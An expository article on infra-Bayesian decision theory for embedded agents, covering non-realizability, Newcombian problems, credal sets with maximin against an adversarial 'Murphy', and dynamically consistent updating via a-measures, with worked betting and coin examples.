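# Infra-Bayesian decision theory for embedded agents and policy selection

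## What goes wrong when a Bayesian agent is part of the world it reasons about?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and decision for agents that cannot describe their world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, set it out in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They now refer newcomers to a later exposition, which opens with Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). An infra-Bayesian agent may hold a set of probability distributions instead of the single one a Bayesian agent holds. It picks the course of action whose worst result within the set is best.

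Infra-Bayesian decision theory grew out of a difficulty with the standard account of rational choice, in which an agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. That account suits an agent that is outside its world, like a person playing a video game. Two of its assumptions fail when the agent runs on hardware in the world, alongside other agents that can study it.

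### The classical agent

Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) lays out the definitions used in the standard account. At each time step the agent takes an action from a finite set and then receives an observation from another finite set. A history is a finite sequence of these action-observation pairs. An environment is a function that takes a history and the agent's next action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Policies may randomise, though in any fixed environment some deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy.

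A policy π and an environment μ together fix the probability of every history. If each action in the history a₀o₀a₁o₁… is the one that π prescribes, the probability is the product

μ(o₀ | a₀) × μ(o₁ | a₀o₀, a₁) × …

and if any action departs from π, the probability is zero. Utility is a number attached to the whole course of events, usually a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less. (Gelb works with losses, which only flips the sign.)

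The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior ζ, a probability for each environment on its list. After a history h it moves to the posterior

ζ(μ | h) = ζ(μ) · μ(h) / Σ ζ(ν) · ν(h),

where μ(h) is the product of observation probabilities above and the sum runs over every environment ν on the list. A Bayes-optimal policy is one that maximises expected utility averaged over the prior.

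Gelb borrows an example from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in which an agent's first move determines whether it spends eternity in heaven or hell. In an environment called HeavenHell, moving left leads to heaven and moving right leads to hell. A second environment reverses the two. Suppose the agent gives HeavenHell a prior probability of 0.4 and the second environment 0.6, and that heaven is worth 1 and hell 0. Every policy that starts with left then has an expected utility of 0.4, and every policy that starts with right has 0.6, so a Bayesian agent goes right. Its first observation reveals which environment it is in, but by then it can't change the outcome. If it ends up in hell, it was unlucky but didn't reason badly.

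Two assumptions are easy to miss here. First, the agent's prior must give the true environment a probability above zero. Learning theorists call this realizability, and game theorists say the prior has a "grain of truth". Second, an environment takes only a history and an action as input, so what the agent observes in one situation cannot depend on what it would have done in another.

### An agent inside its environment

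Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her choice is a fact about that environment, her mind is a small part of it, and other parts may contain copies or models of her.

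Demski and Garrabrant call an agent like Emmy embedded. Such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. They warn against treating these as four separate problems. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's output channel is.

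The best-known formal model of an agent like Alexei is Hutter's AIXI, an idealised Bayesian whose prior covers every computable environment and gives more weight to those that a short program can generate. AIXI itself is not computable, so its prior excludes any environment that contains AIXI or anything as powerful. This does no harm in a model of a player outside the game, but it rules out Emmy's situation.

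### Why the true environment is missing from the list

AIXI is an extreme case, but Appel and Kosoy argue that even a more modest agent cannot fit inside its own hypotheses. To make predictions, an agent has to compute what follows from every hypothesis it uses, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the agent as a whole. The real world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents that are more complex still. An exact description of the world therefore takes at least as much computation as the agent, so it is not among the hypotheses. Its prior probability is zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero because the rule only multiplies and rescales. A bigger agent has the same problem, because the world that contains it is bigger by the same amount.

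Kosoy gave a second argument, closer to the paradoxes of logic, in an interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent with a perfect model of itself could predict its own next action and then do the opposite. She also said that Bayesians hold a mistaken "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. They give this a probability of one because all their hypotheses are simple.

A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that complexity is the right thing to measure, because a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis that it can't feasibly evaluate. For example, one function on graphs returns the size of the largest clique (a group of points all joined to each other), and another returns the size of the largest independent set (a group of points with no joins between them). No known method computes either efficiently on large graphs. But a learner that can ask questions needs only one query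 to tell which function it faces. It submits a graph in which every point is joined to every other, for which the clique function returns the number of points and the independent set function returns 1.

The reply in the same thread accepted the example but called it contrived. A hypothesis class for the real world would have to be possible to write down, feasible to learn and broad enough to contain an exact description of the universe, and it is very hard to see how one class could be all three. Another problem with the objection is that a Bayesian agent must plan with its hypotheses as well as identify the right one, and a learner that knows it faces the clique function still cannot predict what the function returns on the next large graph. The argument from complexity holds for agents that choose by computing expected utilities, though it is not a theorem about all learning.

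The one known way around this problem is to use "reflective oracles", a construction that lets several agents hold exact hypotheses about one another. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute devised it. Kosoy considers it fragile because the agents must agree beforehand on which oracle and what type of prior to use, and agents meeting for the first time have no such agreement.

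### What the posterior does without the truth

With realizability, a Bayesian has a strong guarantee. Under the merging-of-opinions theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the predictions of an agent that keeps to one policy converge on what actually happens. (Even then, as Gelb notes, the agent may stay wrong about what would have happened under a different policy, a gap that matters a good deal once predictors enter.)

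Without realizability, there is still a limit on how much worse a Bayesian agent predicts than any one of its hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts in proportion to their posterior probability. The agent's prediction is a weighted average of the experts' predictions, so it gives any sequence of evidence at least the probability that a given expert gave it, times the prior trust in that expert. If predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, the agent's total score is never more than log(1/p) below that of an expert with prior probability p. For an expert with a prior of one in a thousand, this limit is about ten bits over all time.

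This bound applies only to prediction, and only relative to the experts on the list. Demski and Garrabrant list problems that can still occur: the posterior may oscillate forever, the probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of even simple quantities, such as an average, may be arbitrarily far off, and the agent may misidentify causes. The situation is worse for actions, because the optimality results they cite for AIXI's choices all assume realizability.

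In an example from Gelb, an agent watches a coin and assumes that the flips are independent with some fixed bias, all biases being equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule then gives Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n flips with k heads, the chance of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the agent misses the pattern, but its prediction settles on one half, which is a tolerable summary. The prediction never settles if the coin instead produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before.

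| Flips so far | Run just ended | Heads so far | Predicted chance of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 head | 1 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 2 tails | 1 | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 4 heads | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 8 tails | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 16 heads | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 32 tails | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

The prediction swings between about one third and two thirds forever. At the end of each run, the agent gives roughly two-to-one odds on the outcome that is about to stop occurring, and it stays wrong for longer each time. A richer prior would include this pattern, but the argument from computational requirements implies that every prior an agent can actually use leaves out some other pattern.

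Gelb's second example replaces the coin with an opponent who can predict the agent's bets, and the agent loses money. Omega, the customary name for a very good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks one of them. Bob, a Bayesian, may bet on yes, bet on no or decline; a correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob assumes that his bet has no influence on the answer. Whatever probability he gives to yes, he considers at least one of the two answers 50% likely or more, so he always expects some bet to earn at least five cents on average. But Omega knows the answers and how Bob would bet on each question. Bob would be right on both only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he would get wrong. His true expected result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round.

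Bob cannot avoid losing by adjusting his probabilities. If he concludes that betting yes tends to lose, he switches to no, and Omega switches questions. The quantity he needs to estimate depends on his own betting rule, and his hypotheses cannot represent that dependence.

### When the environment responds to the policy

Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example. A candidate applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is a superb judge of character or, if the candidate is a program, has read its source code, and she hires only candidates who would not steal. Her decision depends on what the candidate would do inside the building, but it gets inside only if she hires it. In the classical set-up, the observation "hired" can depend only on the history before it, which does not include the later temptation to steal.

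Trial and error does not fix this. Learning agents commonly explore by taking a random action now and then. If the candidate does so, a single random theft may go well, since the interviewer could not have predicted it. An agent that concluded from this that stealing was worthwhile, and began to steal regularly, would stop getting hired.

A formal description therefore has to take the policy itself as an input. Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (2025) defines a Newcombian problem as a function that takes the agent's whole policy and the observations so far, and returns probabilities for the next observation. Kosoy regards the need for this as a special case of non-realizability, because an agent cannot predict its own predictor without creating the same self-referential paradox, so the predictor's behaviour lies outside the agent's hypotheses. That seems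 right as far as computing power is concerned. It is still useful to distinguish non-realizability from the lack of a policy input, because more computing power would not by itself turn a function of histories and actions into a function of policies.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before she chooses, a reliable predictor studies her and puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it expects her to one-box. By the time she chooses, nobody can change what the boxes contain.

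Four decision theories matter here, and they divide three to one.

- Causal decision theory: choose the act that causes the best outcome, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. If the chance that the opaque box is full is q, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. The causal decision theorist takes both.
- Evidential decision theory: choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, in other words the act that would be the best news. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The evidential decision theorist takes one.
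- Functional decision theory: treat the choice as the output of a mathematical function, and pick the output that leads to the best outcome wherever that function is at work. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the chooser and the predictor's model of her to two sound calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which cannot disagree about a sum. The functional decision theorist takes one.
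- Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009: do whatever an earlier self would have committed to before the observations came in. Before the predictor makes its study, a commitment to one-boxing is worth far more than a commitment to two-boxing. The updateless agent takes one.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus on who is right, and he sides with the causal theorists on the cases that could really occur. The evidential calculation favours one box once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, and a predictor could exceed that using ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose. Neal argues that it is a mistake to give up the extra $1,000 against such a predictor. He thinks near-perfect prediction, however, would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, and then she cannot tell whether she is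 the original or the simulation. Her choice may therefore cause the box to be filled, so causal reasoning also favours taking one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the older defence of two-boxing, that the predictor rewards irrational people. They argue that the predictor pays based on the action it expects, regardless of how the chooser arrives at it, so anyone can collect the money by predictably taking one box.

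Neal's simulation case is the closer match for embedded agents that are programs, since a predictor with the source code can run it. But the infra-Bayesian literature does not settle the philosophical dispute. Gelb defines the optimal policy of a Newcombian problem as the one with the lowest expected loss when the environment receives that policy as its input. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing yields $1 million and two-boxing yields $1,000, so one-boxing is optimal by definition. A causal decision theorist would accept the arithmetic but reject the definition, arguing that someone standing in front of two closed boxes is choosing an act and no longer choosing a policy. Readers who share that view can still treat the theory as an answer to the narrower question of how an agent could learn to get the higher payoff.

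Demski and Garrabrant point out that updateless decision theory, which looks like the natural candidate for that narrower question, makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might come up. This is the realizability assumption again, and an embedded agent needs a way to choose whole policies without a complete list of the worlds it might be in. Appel and Kosoy let a hypothesis be a set of possibilities, so that an agent can believe that every other bit of a sequence is zero and hold no view about the rest. Their agent judges each policy against an imagined adversary, Murphy, who sees the policy before choosing the worst possibility in the set. What the agent would do can therefore affect the environment it meets.

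## How does an infra-Bayesian agent represent what it does not know?

An agent might observe a sequence in which every even-numbered bit is 0 but find no pattern in the odd-numbered bits, which may come from a process too complex for it to compute. A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over whole sequences, so it must also assign probabilities to the odd bits. In the AXRP interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy treated a hypothesis as a property that the world might have, such as "all even bits are 0". The agent represents this property by the set of all distributions that give the property probability one. In some of these distributions, the odd bits are fair coin tosses. In others, they are all 1 or form a sequence that no computer could generate.

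### Credal sets and the worst case

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, to which people can attach probabilities, from what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, to which they cannot. Knightian uncertainty differs from holding a probability with low confidence. In an example that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A Bayesian would normally give red a probability of one half, just as she would if she knew the urn held fifty of each. An infra-Bayesian also uses one half for the known urn, but for the unknown urn she uses the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1. If she learns that at most 25 balls are red, the set shrinks to the interval from 0 to 0.25.

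Such a set is a credal set if it is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed, meaning that it contains its own limits, so a worst member always exists. Adding the averages does not change the worst-case expected utility, because the expected utility of an average lies between those of the distributions being averaged.

Write U(π) for the utility that a policy π earns, which depends on how the world turns out, and E_P for the expectation under a distribution P. The lower expectation of π over a credal set C is

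V(π) = min { E_P[U(π)] : P in C },

and the agent picks the policy with the highest V. This is the maximin rule, in which Murphy carries out the minimisation. If the agent's actions influence what happens, the set contains environments, and each policy gives rise to its own credal set over histories. The rule stays the same.

If the true distribution is in C, the agent's expected utility is at least V(π), because no distribution in C gives less. Appel and Kosoy note that the agent will do better than this when it is not playing against an adversary.

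An infra-Bayesian agent bets cautiously. *Untangling Infrabayesianism* describes someone who would bet on rain tomorrow at odds of 9 to 1 and against rain at 1 to 3, but would take neither side at any odds in between. Her credal set is the interval from 0.1 to 0.25. Each bet breaks even in its worst case, which is a 0.1 chance of rain for the bet on rain and a 0.25 chance for the bet against it. A Bayesian has a single probability of rain, so she will take one side at any odds except her break-even odds, where she is indifferent.

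### Betting on the bits

Suppose the agent can bet one unit at even odds on each bit before it appears, or decline. With four bits to come, it can bet on 0 for the second and fourth bits and decline the others. It then gains two units under every distribution in its credal set. If it also bets on 0 for the first bit, its lower expectation falls to one unit, because the set includes a distribution in which that bit is certainly 1. Betting on the third bit as well lowers it to zero.

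More elaborate schemes, such as betting on an odd bit only after certain earlier bits, do no better, because Murphy knows the policy and can pick a sequence that triggers the bet and makes it lose. The best policy therefore bets on the even bits and declines to bet on any odd ones.

A Bayesian needs a prior for the odd bits before she can decide. With a prior of one half, she is indifferent between betting on them and declining. With a prior of 0.6 for 0, she bets on 0 and expects to gain 0.2 units per bet, but if only a third of the odd bits are 0, she loses a third of a unit per bet on average. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, make the general point that a Bayesian has to turn a constraint into a precise prior before she can act on it. They add that a sensible prior may lead to the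 same action as the maximin rule, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that it doesn't have to choose a prior.

The rule also lets an agent avoid Bob's loss of 47.5 cents a round. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives Bob an infra-Bayesian counterpart, Ingrid, whose credal set leaves open how Omega chooses between its two questions. If she plans to bet on both, the set includes an Omega that asks a question she will get wrong whenever it can, so her lower expectation is also a loss of 47.5 cents. Planning to bet on only one is slightly worse, with an average loss of 50 cents, because Murphy can have Omega ask that question only when she would lose. Declining to bet is worth zero, so Ingrid declines. She can reach this decision without a model of how Omega predicts her, as long as her credal set includes what Omega actually does.

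If Omega actually picks its questions by tossing a coin, Bob earns five cents a round on average, while Ingrid earns nothing because of her caution.

### Why not average over the set?

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explains that putting a prior over all the distributions in the credal set does not preserve the guarantee, because averaging them gives a single distribution. If the agent assumes that the odd bits are fair coin tosses but two thirds of them are actually 0, reality is outside its prior, though still inside the credal set.

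She added that wrong beliefs about the odd bits can also spoil what the agent learns about the even ones. Suppose that all the even bits and nine tenths of the odd bits are 0, and that a Bayesian has two hypotheses, equally likely at the start:

- A: the even bits are always 0, and the odd bits are fair coin tosses.
- B: each even bit is 0 with probability 0.75, and each odd bit is 0 with probability 0.8.

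Hypothesis A is exactly right about the even bits, but it gives each pair of bits a probability of 0.5. B gives a pair about 0.52 on average (the geometric mean), because it predicts the odd bits much better. After a hundred pairs, the posterior odds are about 80 to 1 in favour of B. The agent now expects a quarter of the even bits to be 1, although every even bit so far has been 0.

This happens because the hypotheses tie the even and odd bits together. A prior that treated the two halves as independent would have learned the even bits correctly, so Kosoy's warning does not apply to every Bayesian. But an agent in a complicated world may not know in advance which parts it can treat separately. A credal set that fixes only the even bits avoids the problem, because no sequence of odd bits can count as evidence against it.

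A comment in the discussion thread *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* partly supports the view that maximin is Bayesianism with a pessimistic prior. If the agent has random bits that its environment cannot predict, maximin amounts to an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game against Murphy. This strategy is a best response to Murphy's own, so a Bayesian who expected Murphy's strategy could choose the maximin strategy too, but she could also choose others. In the betting game, Murphy's equilibrium strategy is to toss a fair coin for each odd bit. Against fair coins, declining and always betting on 0 both earn zero on average, so the Bayesian has no reason to prefer either, although only declining is safe if the coins turn out not to be fair.

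The pessimistic prior also changes with the stakes. If a winning bet on 0 paid three units instead of one, Murphy would do best to make 0 come up a third of the time. A Bayesian's beliefs about the bits should not depend on which bets are on offer. So some prior reproduces the maximin rule for a single decision problem, but no one prior does so for all of them.

### Weights for some uncertainty, Murphy for the rest

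Infra-Bayesianism keeps ordinary probabilities wherever the agent has grounds for them, because an agent that left everything to Murphy would learn little. Aryal and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining hypotheses. They define both for a-measures, which attach a weight and a constant to each distribution, but credal sets are enough to show the difference.

A classical mixture uses weights. For credal sets C₁ and C₂ with weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to one, it is the set

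w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ = { w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ : P₁ in C₁, P₂ in C₂ }.

Its lower expectation is w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π), where V₁ and V₂ are the lower expectations over the separate sets. This is because Murphy picks P₁ and P₂ independently, so he minimizes the sum by minimizing each term.

A Knightian mixture combines C₁ and C₂ without weights, by taking their union and adding the averages needed to make it convex. Its lower expectation is the smaller of V₁(π) and V₂(π). Here Murphy chooses both which hypothesis is true and what happens under it.

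Suppose C₁ is the property "all even bits are 0", C₂ is the property "all even bits are 1", and the agent is offered a one-unit bet that the second bit is 0. With weights of 0.8 on C₁ and 0.2 on C₂, the bet is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so the agent takes it. Without weights, the bet is worth −1, so the agent declines. In either case, the agent declines to bet on the first bit, because both hypotheses let Murphy choose that bit.

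A full infra-Bayesian prior works like the weighted version, with many more hypotheses. One credal set may contain the distributions in which the even bits are all 0, another those in which they alternate, and another those in which they spell out the binary digits of π. The agent gives each set a weight ζ(i) and chooses the policy that maximises

ζ(1)V₁(π) + ζ(2)V₂(π) + …

Kosoy described this to Filan as an average of minima and pointed out that the agent can equally well merge all the sets into one and take a single minimum. If every set contains just one distribution, Murphy has nothing to choose and the formula becomes ordinary expected utility. Bayesianism is the special case of the theory in which the agent has a probability for everything.

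### Older versions of the idea

Economists had the maximin rule long before infra-Bayesianism. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). They weakened the standard independence axiom, which requires that an agent indifferent between bets f and g is also indifferent between a coin toss that yields f or h and one that yields g or h, for any third bet h. They require this only if h pays the same amount whatever happens. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which requires that a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either.

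The odd bits show why the agent's preferences can't satisfy full independence. Let f pay one unit if the first bit is 0, and let g pay one unit if it is 1. Each has a lower expectation of zero, so the agent is indifferent between them. A fair coin toss between f and g has an expected payoff of half a unit whatever the bit is. If h is g, independence makes this toss as good as a toss between g and g, which is just g and has a lower expectation of zero. But a maximin agent prefers the toss between f and g because it hedges against the unknown bit. A critic who regards independence as a requirement of rationality will count this against the theory, while a defender will say that it's sensible to hedge against an unknown probability.

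The hedge works only if Murphy cannot foresee the coin toss. Appel and Kosoy do not want to assume that an embedded agent has such a coin, because its random number generator is part of the environment and may be biased or readable by others, so they use deterministic policies and let the agent consult a generator as one of its actions. Kosoy told Filan that a paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler contains an update rule equivalent to hers, though in a different mathematical form.

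Philosophers and statisticians developed the sets themselves under the name "imprecise probability". Aryal and colleagues cite Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) as foundations. Walley interpreted a lower expectation as the most an agent would pay for a gamble. Someone whose probability of rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.25 would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and would sell one for 25 cents or more. Walley allowed an agent to have no preference between some gambles, whereas the maximin rule ranks them all.

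The sets can also come from data. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring them from several training datasets whose distributions differ, and derives bounds on the error of models learned this way. Murphy then chooses from a range based on observed variation, though that range may still miss kinds of change that don't appear in any of the datasets.

Robust Markov decision processes are the closest relative within reinforcement learning. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next state. Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, studied a version in 2005 in which the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and plans for the worst. In the simplest case, nature picks afresh from the set at every state and action. The best plan then follows from working backwards, with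 the value of a state s given by

V(s) = max over a of min over p of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ],

where r is the reward, γ discounts the future and the sum runs over possible next states s′.

This method requires nature's choices to be independent. The union of "all even bits are 0" and "all even bits are 1" breaks that condition, because Murphy chooses once and the second bit determines every later even bit. Aryal and colleagues say robust models also differ from infra-Bayesianism because they usually assume an environment that does not depend on the policy. Infra-Bayesianism also plans for the worst case, but it needs more general hypotheses to represent predictors and properties that link distant events.

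### Does Murphy paralyse the agent?

An agent that plans for the worst seems unable to choose, since something terrible could happen whatever it does. A commenter on Appel and Kosoy's introduction raised this worry with the example of a gambler choosing between slot machines while a meteor might come through the ceiling. The commenter wanted the gambler to be able to ignore the meteor.

According to the reply in the thread, the gambler usually can. Suppose she gives 95% to the hypothesis that the machines behave normally and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Under the second hypothesis, Murphy kills her whichever machine she plays. The hypothesis therefore adds the same amount to the value of every policy and doesn't affect her choice. The hypothesis that a meteor will bring everlasting bliss to everyone would have no effect for the same reason. In general, a hypothesis affects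 the choice only if it makes some policies better than others.

The commenter answered that the meteor might leave a few things worth doing, such as saying tearful goodbyes, and that a maximin agent would then spend much of its time on those. The table uses invented utilities to show when this is right. Its third column of figures uses the 95% and 5% weights, and its last column lets Murphy alone decide whether the meteor strikes.

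| Plan for the day | Normal day | Meteor | Weighted | No weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play the better machine | 0.60 | 0 | 0.570 | 0 |
| Play the worse machine | 0.40 | 0 | 0.380 | 0 |
| Call home, then play the better machine | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.573 | 0.25 |
| Say goodbyes all day | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

The commenter is right that the agent says goodbyes all day if it has no weights, but with weights it makes a short call and goes back to gambling. The person replying in the thread makes the same distinction, conceding the case of full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor. Under ordinary probabilities, they argue, the meteor matters only for precautions that sacrifice very little on a normal day, such as calling one's parents.

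This answers the charge of general paralysis, but the answer depends on giving the meteor a weight of 5%. Knightian uncertainty is meant for cases where the agent has no grounds for a probability, and the theory doesn't determine which doubts get a weight and which are left to Murphy. The weights could come from a prior that favours simple hypotheses, with each hypothesis then widened into a credal set that is easier to compute. This gives a designer a starting point, but it doesn't show that the meteor should get 5% instead of 50%. Leaving too much to Murphy can make an agent perform worse. In simulations by Aryal and colleagues, an agent that left open whether its world was dangerous did much worse than Bayesian agents when nearly every world was safe.

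A hypothesis with a small weight can also determine the agent's choice if the stakes under it are large enough. If a normal day has 95% of the weight and the meteor has 5%, and they favour different plans, the agent chooses the plan that is better under the meteor whenever the difference in utility between the plans is more than 19 times as large there as on a normal day. The same threshold applies to a Bayesian with the same weights, but she averages over what a vague hypothesis allows, while the infra-Bayesian uses its worst case. Bounding the utilities limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

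The commenter also had a practical complaint that the reply does not address. They had hoped to avoid evaluating utility over all possibilities, but the agent has to work out its worst case for every plan before it can discover that the meteor makes no difference. A review under the same introduction lists this kind of global worst-case reasoning among the physically impossible operations that the framework still relies on. A hypothesis that describes only part of the world is simpler to state, but finding its worst completion can still take more computation than an embedded agent has.

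## How does it update on evidence without abandoning its earlier plan?

In updateless decision theory, an agent chooses a whole policy at the start and never updates its beliefs, since the policy already gives an action for every history. But an agent with limited computing power would rather compute each action when it is needed, using beliefs that reflect what it has seen. This is safe only if the actions it computes later match the policy that looked best at the start.

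Economists call this agreement dynamic consistency. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) defines it for an agent that picks a plan and then learns that some event has happened. After the update, the agent must still consider the plan at least as good as every available alternative that gives the same outcomes in all cases where the event does not happen. Without this restriction on the alternatives, a gambler who had sensibly spread her money over several horses would count as inconsistent if, after the race, she wished she had put it all on the winner.

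A Bayesian is automatically dynamically consistent. For any event, her expected utility is the sum of two terms, one for the outcomes in which the event happens and one for the rest. If two plans differ only when the event happens, they have the same second term, so their ranking depends only on the first. Updating on the event by Bayes' rule divides the first term by the event's probability, which doesn't change the ranking. Hanany and Klibanoff show the converse, that if an expected-utility maximiser changes her probabilities and stays consistent, the new probabilities must be those that Bayes' rule gives. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) presents a result based on dynamic consistency as the standard justification for Bayesian updating in economics.

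This argument fails for a credal set. The obvious update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and then take the worst case over the results. But the distribution that is worst after the event may not be the one that is worst overall, so the second term still matters.

### A coin and two payment rules

Appel and Kosoy show the problem with a small example. A fair coin lands, the agent sees it, and the agent says "heads" or "tails". One of two payment rules is in force, and the agent has no probabilities for which:

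- COPY pays 1 if the agent names the side that is showing and 0 otherwise.
- REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 on tails, whatever the agent says. On heads it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

The agent has four policies, with these expected utilities before the coin lands:

| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side showing | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
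| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is always to say "tails". Suppose the coin shows heads and the agent updates each possibility separately. From then on, "heads" earns 1 under COPY and 0 under REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 under COPY and 1 under REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent. If it breaks the tie by saying "heads", it ends up following the policy of naming the side showing, which guarantees only half as much as always saying "tails".

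The calculation has lost the utility from the other side of the coin. The agent intends to say "tails" on tails, which happens half the time and then pays 1 under COPY and 0.5 under REVERSE HEADS. This part of the plan contributes 0.5 to its expected utility under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. If the agent keeps these amounts and adds what it can still earn on heads, the answers are no longer equal:

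| Answer on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. Each total equals that of the matching policy in the first table, so the two calculations must give the same answer.

The best answer changes if the agent would have said "heads" on tails. It then carries over 0 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" has a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0, so the agent should say "heads", even though it started with the same beliefs and the coin landed the same way.

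Dynamic consistency therefore doesn't make a plan good. An agent that has settled on always saying "heads" has no reason to change its answer when it considers each side of the coin separately, even though the policy guarantees only 0.25. The agent has to compare whole policies to find the best one, and the update then keeps it from abandoning that policy.

### A strict reversal

In the coin example, the agent that updates separately only becomes indifferent. Hanany and Klibanoff give an example, based on another of Ellsberg's urns, in which such an agent strictly prefers to break its plan. The urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black and the other 80 are red or yellow, and the agent's credal set allows between 30 and 50 red. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red, and a correct bet pays 1.

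Suppose a yellow ball also pays 1, whichever bet the agent planned to make. A plan to bet on red then wins with exactly 80 of the 120 balls. A plan to bet on black wins with the 40 black balls and the yellow ones, of which there may be only 30, so its worst case is 70 winning balls, and the agent plans to bet on red.

The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates each distribution separately, it switches to black, because the worst case for black is 40 balls out of 90, or 0.444, and the worst case for red is 30 out of 70, or 0.429. If it also counts the yellow balls, which would have won under either bet, it still compares a worst case of 80 winning balls for red with 70 for black, and it stays with red. In a second version of the game, yellow pays nothing, so there are no yellow wins to count. Black wins with 40 balls and red with as few as 30, so the agent bets on black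 before and after learning that the ball is not yellow. Red in the first version and black in the second are the choices people typically make in Ellsberg's problem.

Another remedy is to restrict the sets. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) cites Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's theorem that updating each distribution separately is consistent if and only if the set is "rectangular". Roughly, a set is rectangular if Murphy can choose what follows each observation independently. A rectangular version of the coin example would let him apply COPY on heads and REVERSE HEADS on tails, or the other way round. The policy of always saying "tails" and the policy of naming the side showing would then each guarantee 0.25 from the start, so indifference after heads would be consistent.

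But the agent then ignores that the same payment rule applies to both sides of the coin, which halves its guarantee. Robust Markov decision processes have the same limitation, so an agent whose hypotheses link distant events needs a different solution.

### The update rule

The coin example shows that, for each possibility, the agent must store a distribution over what may still happen, a weight for that distribution, and the utility from the branches that did not happen. Appel and Kosoy combine these into an a-measure (short for "affine measure"), a pair (λμ, b) in which μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is its weight, and b ≥ 0 is a constant.

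Let f be a function that gives a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome. The a-measure values f at λE_μ[f] + b. A set B of a-measures values it at the minimum,

E_B(f) = min { λE_μ[f] + b : (λμ, b) in B }.

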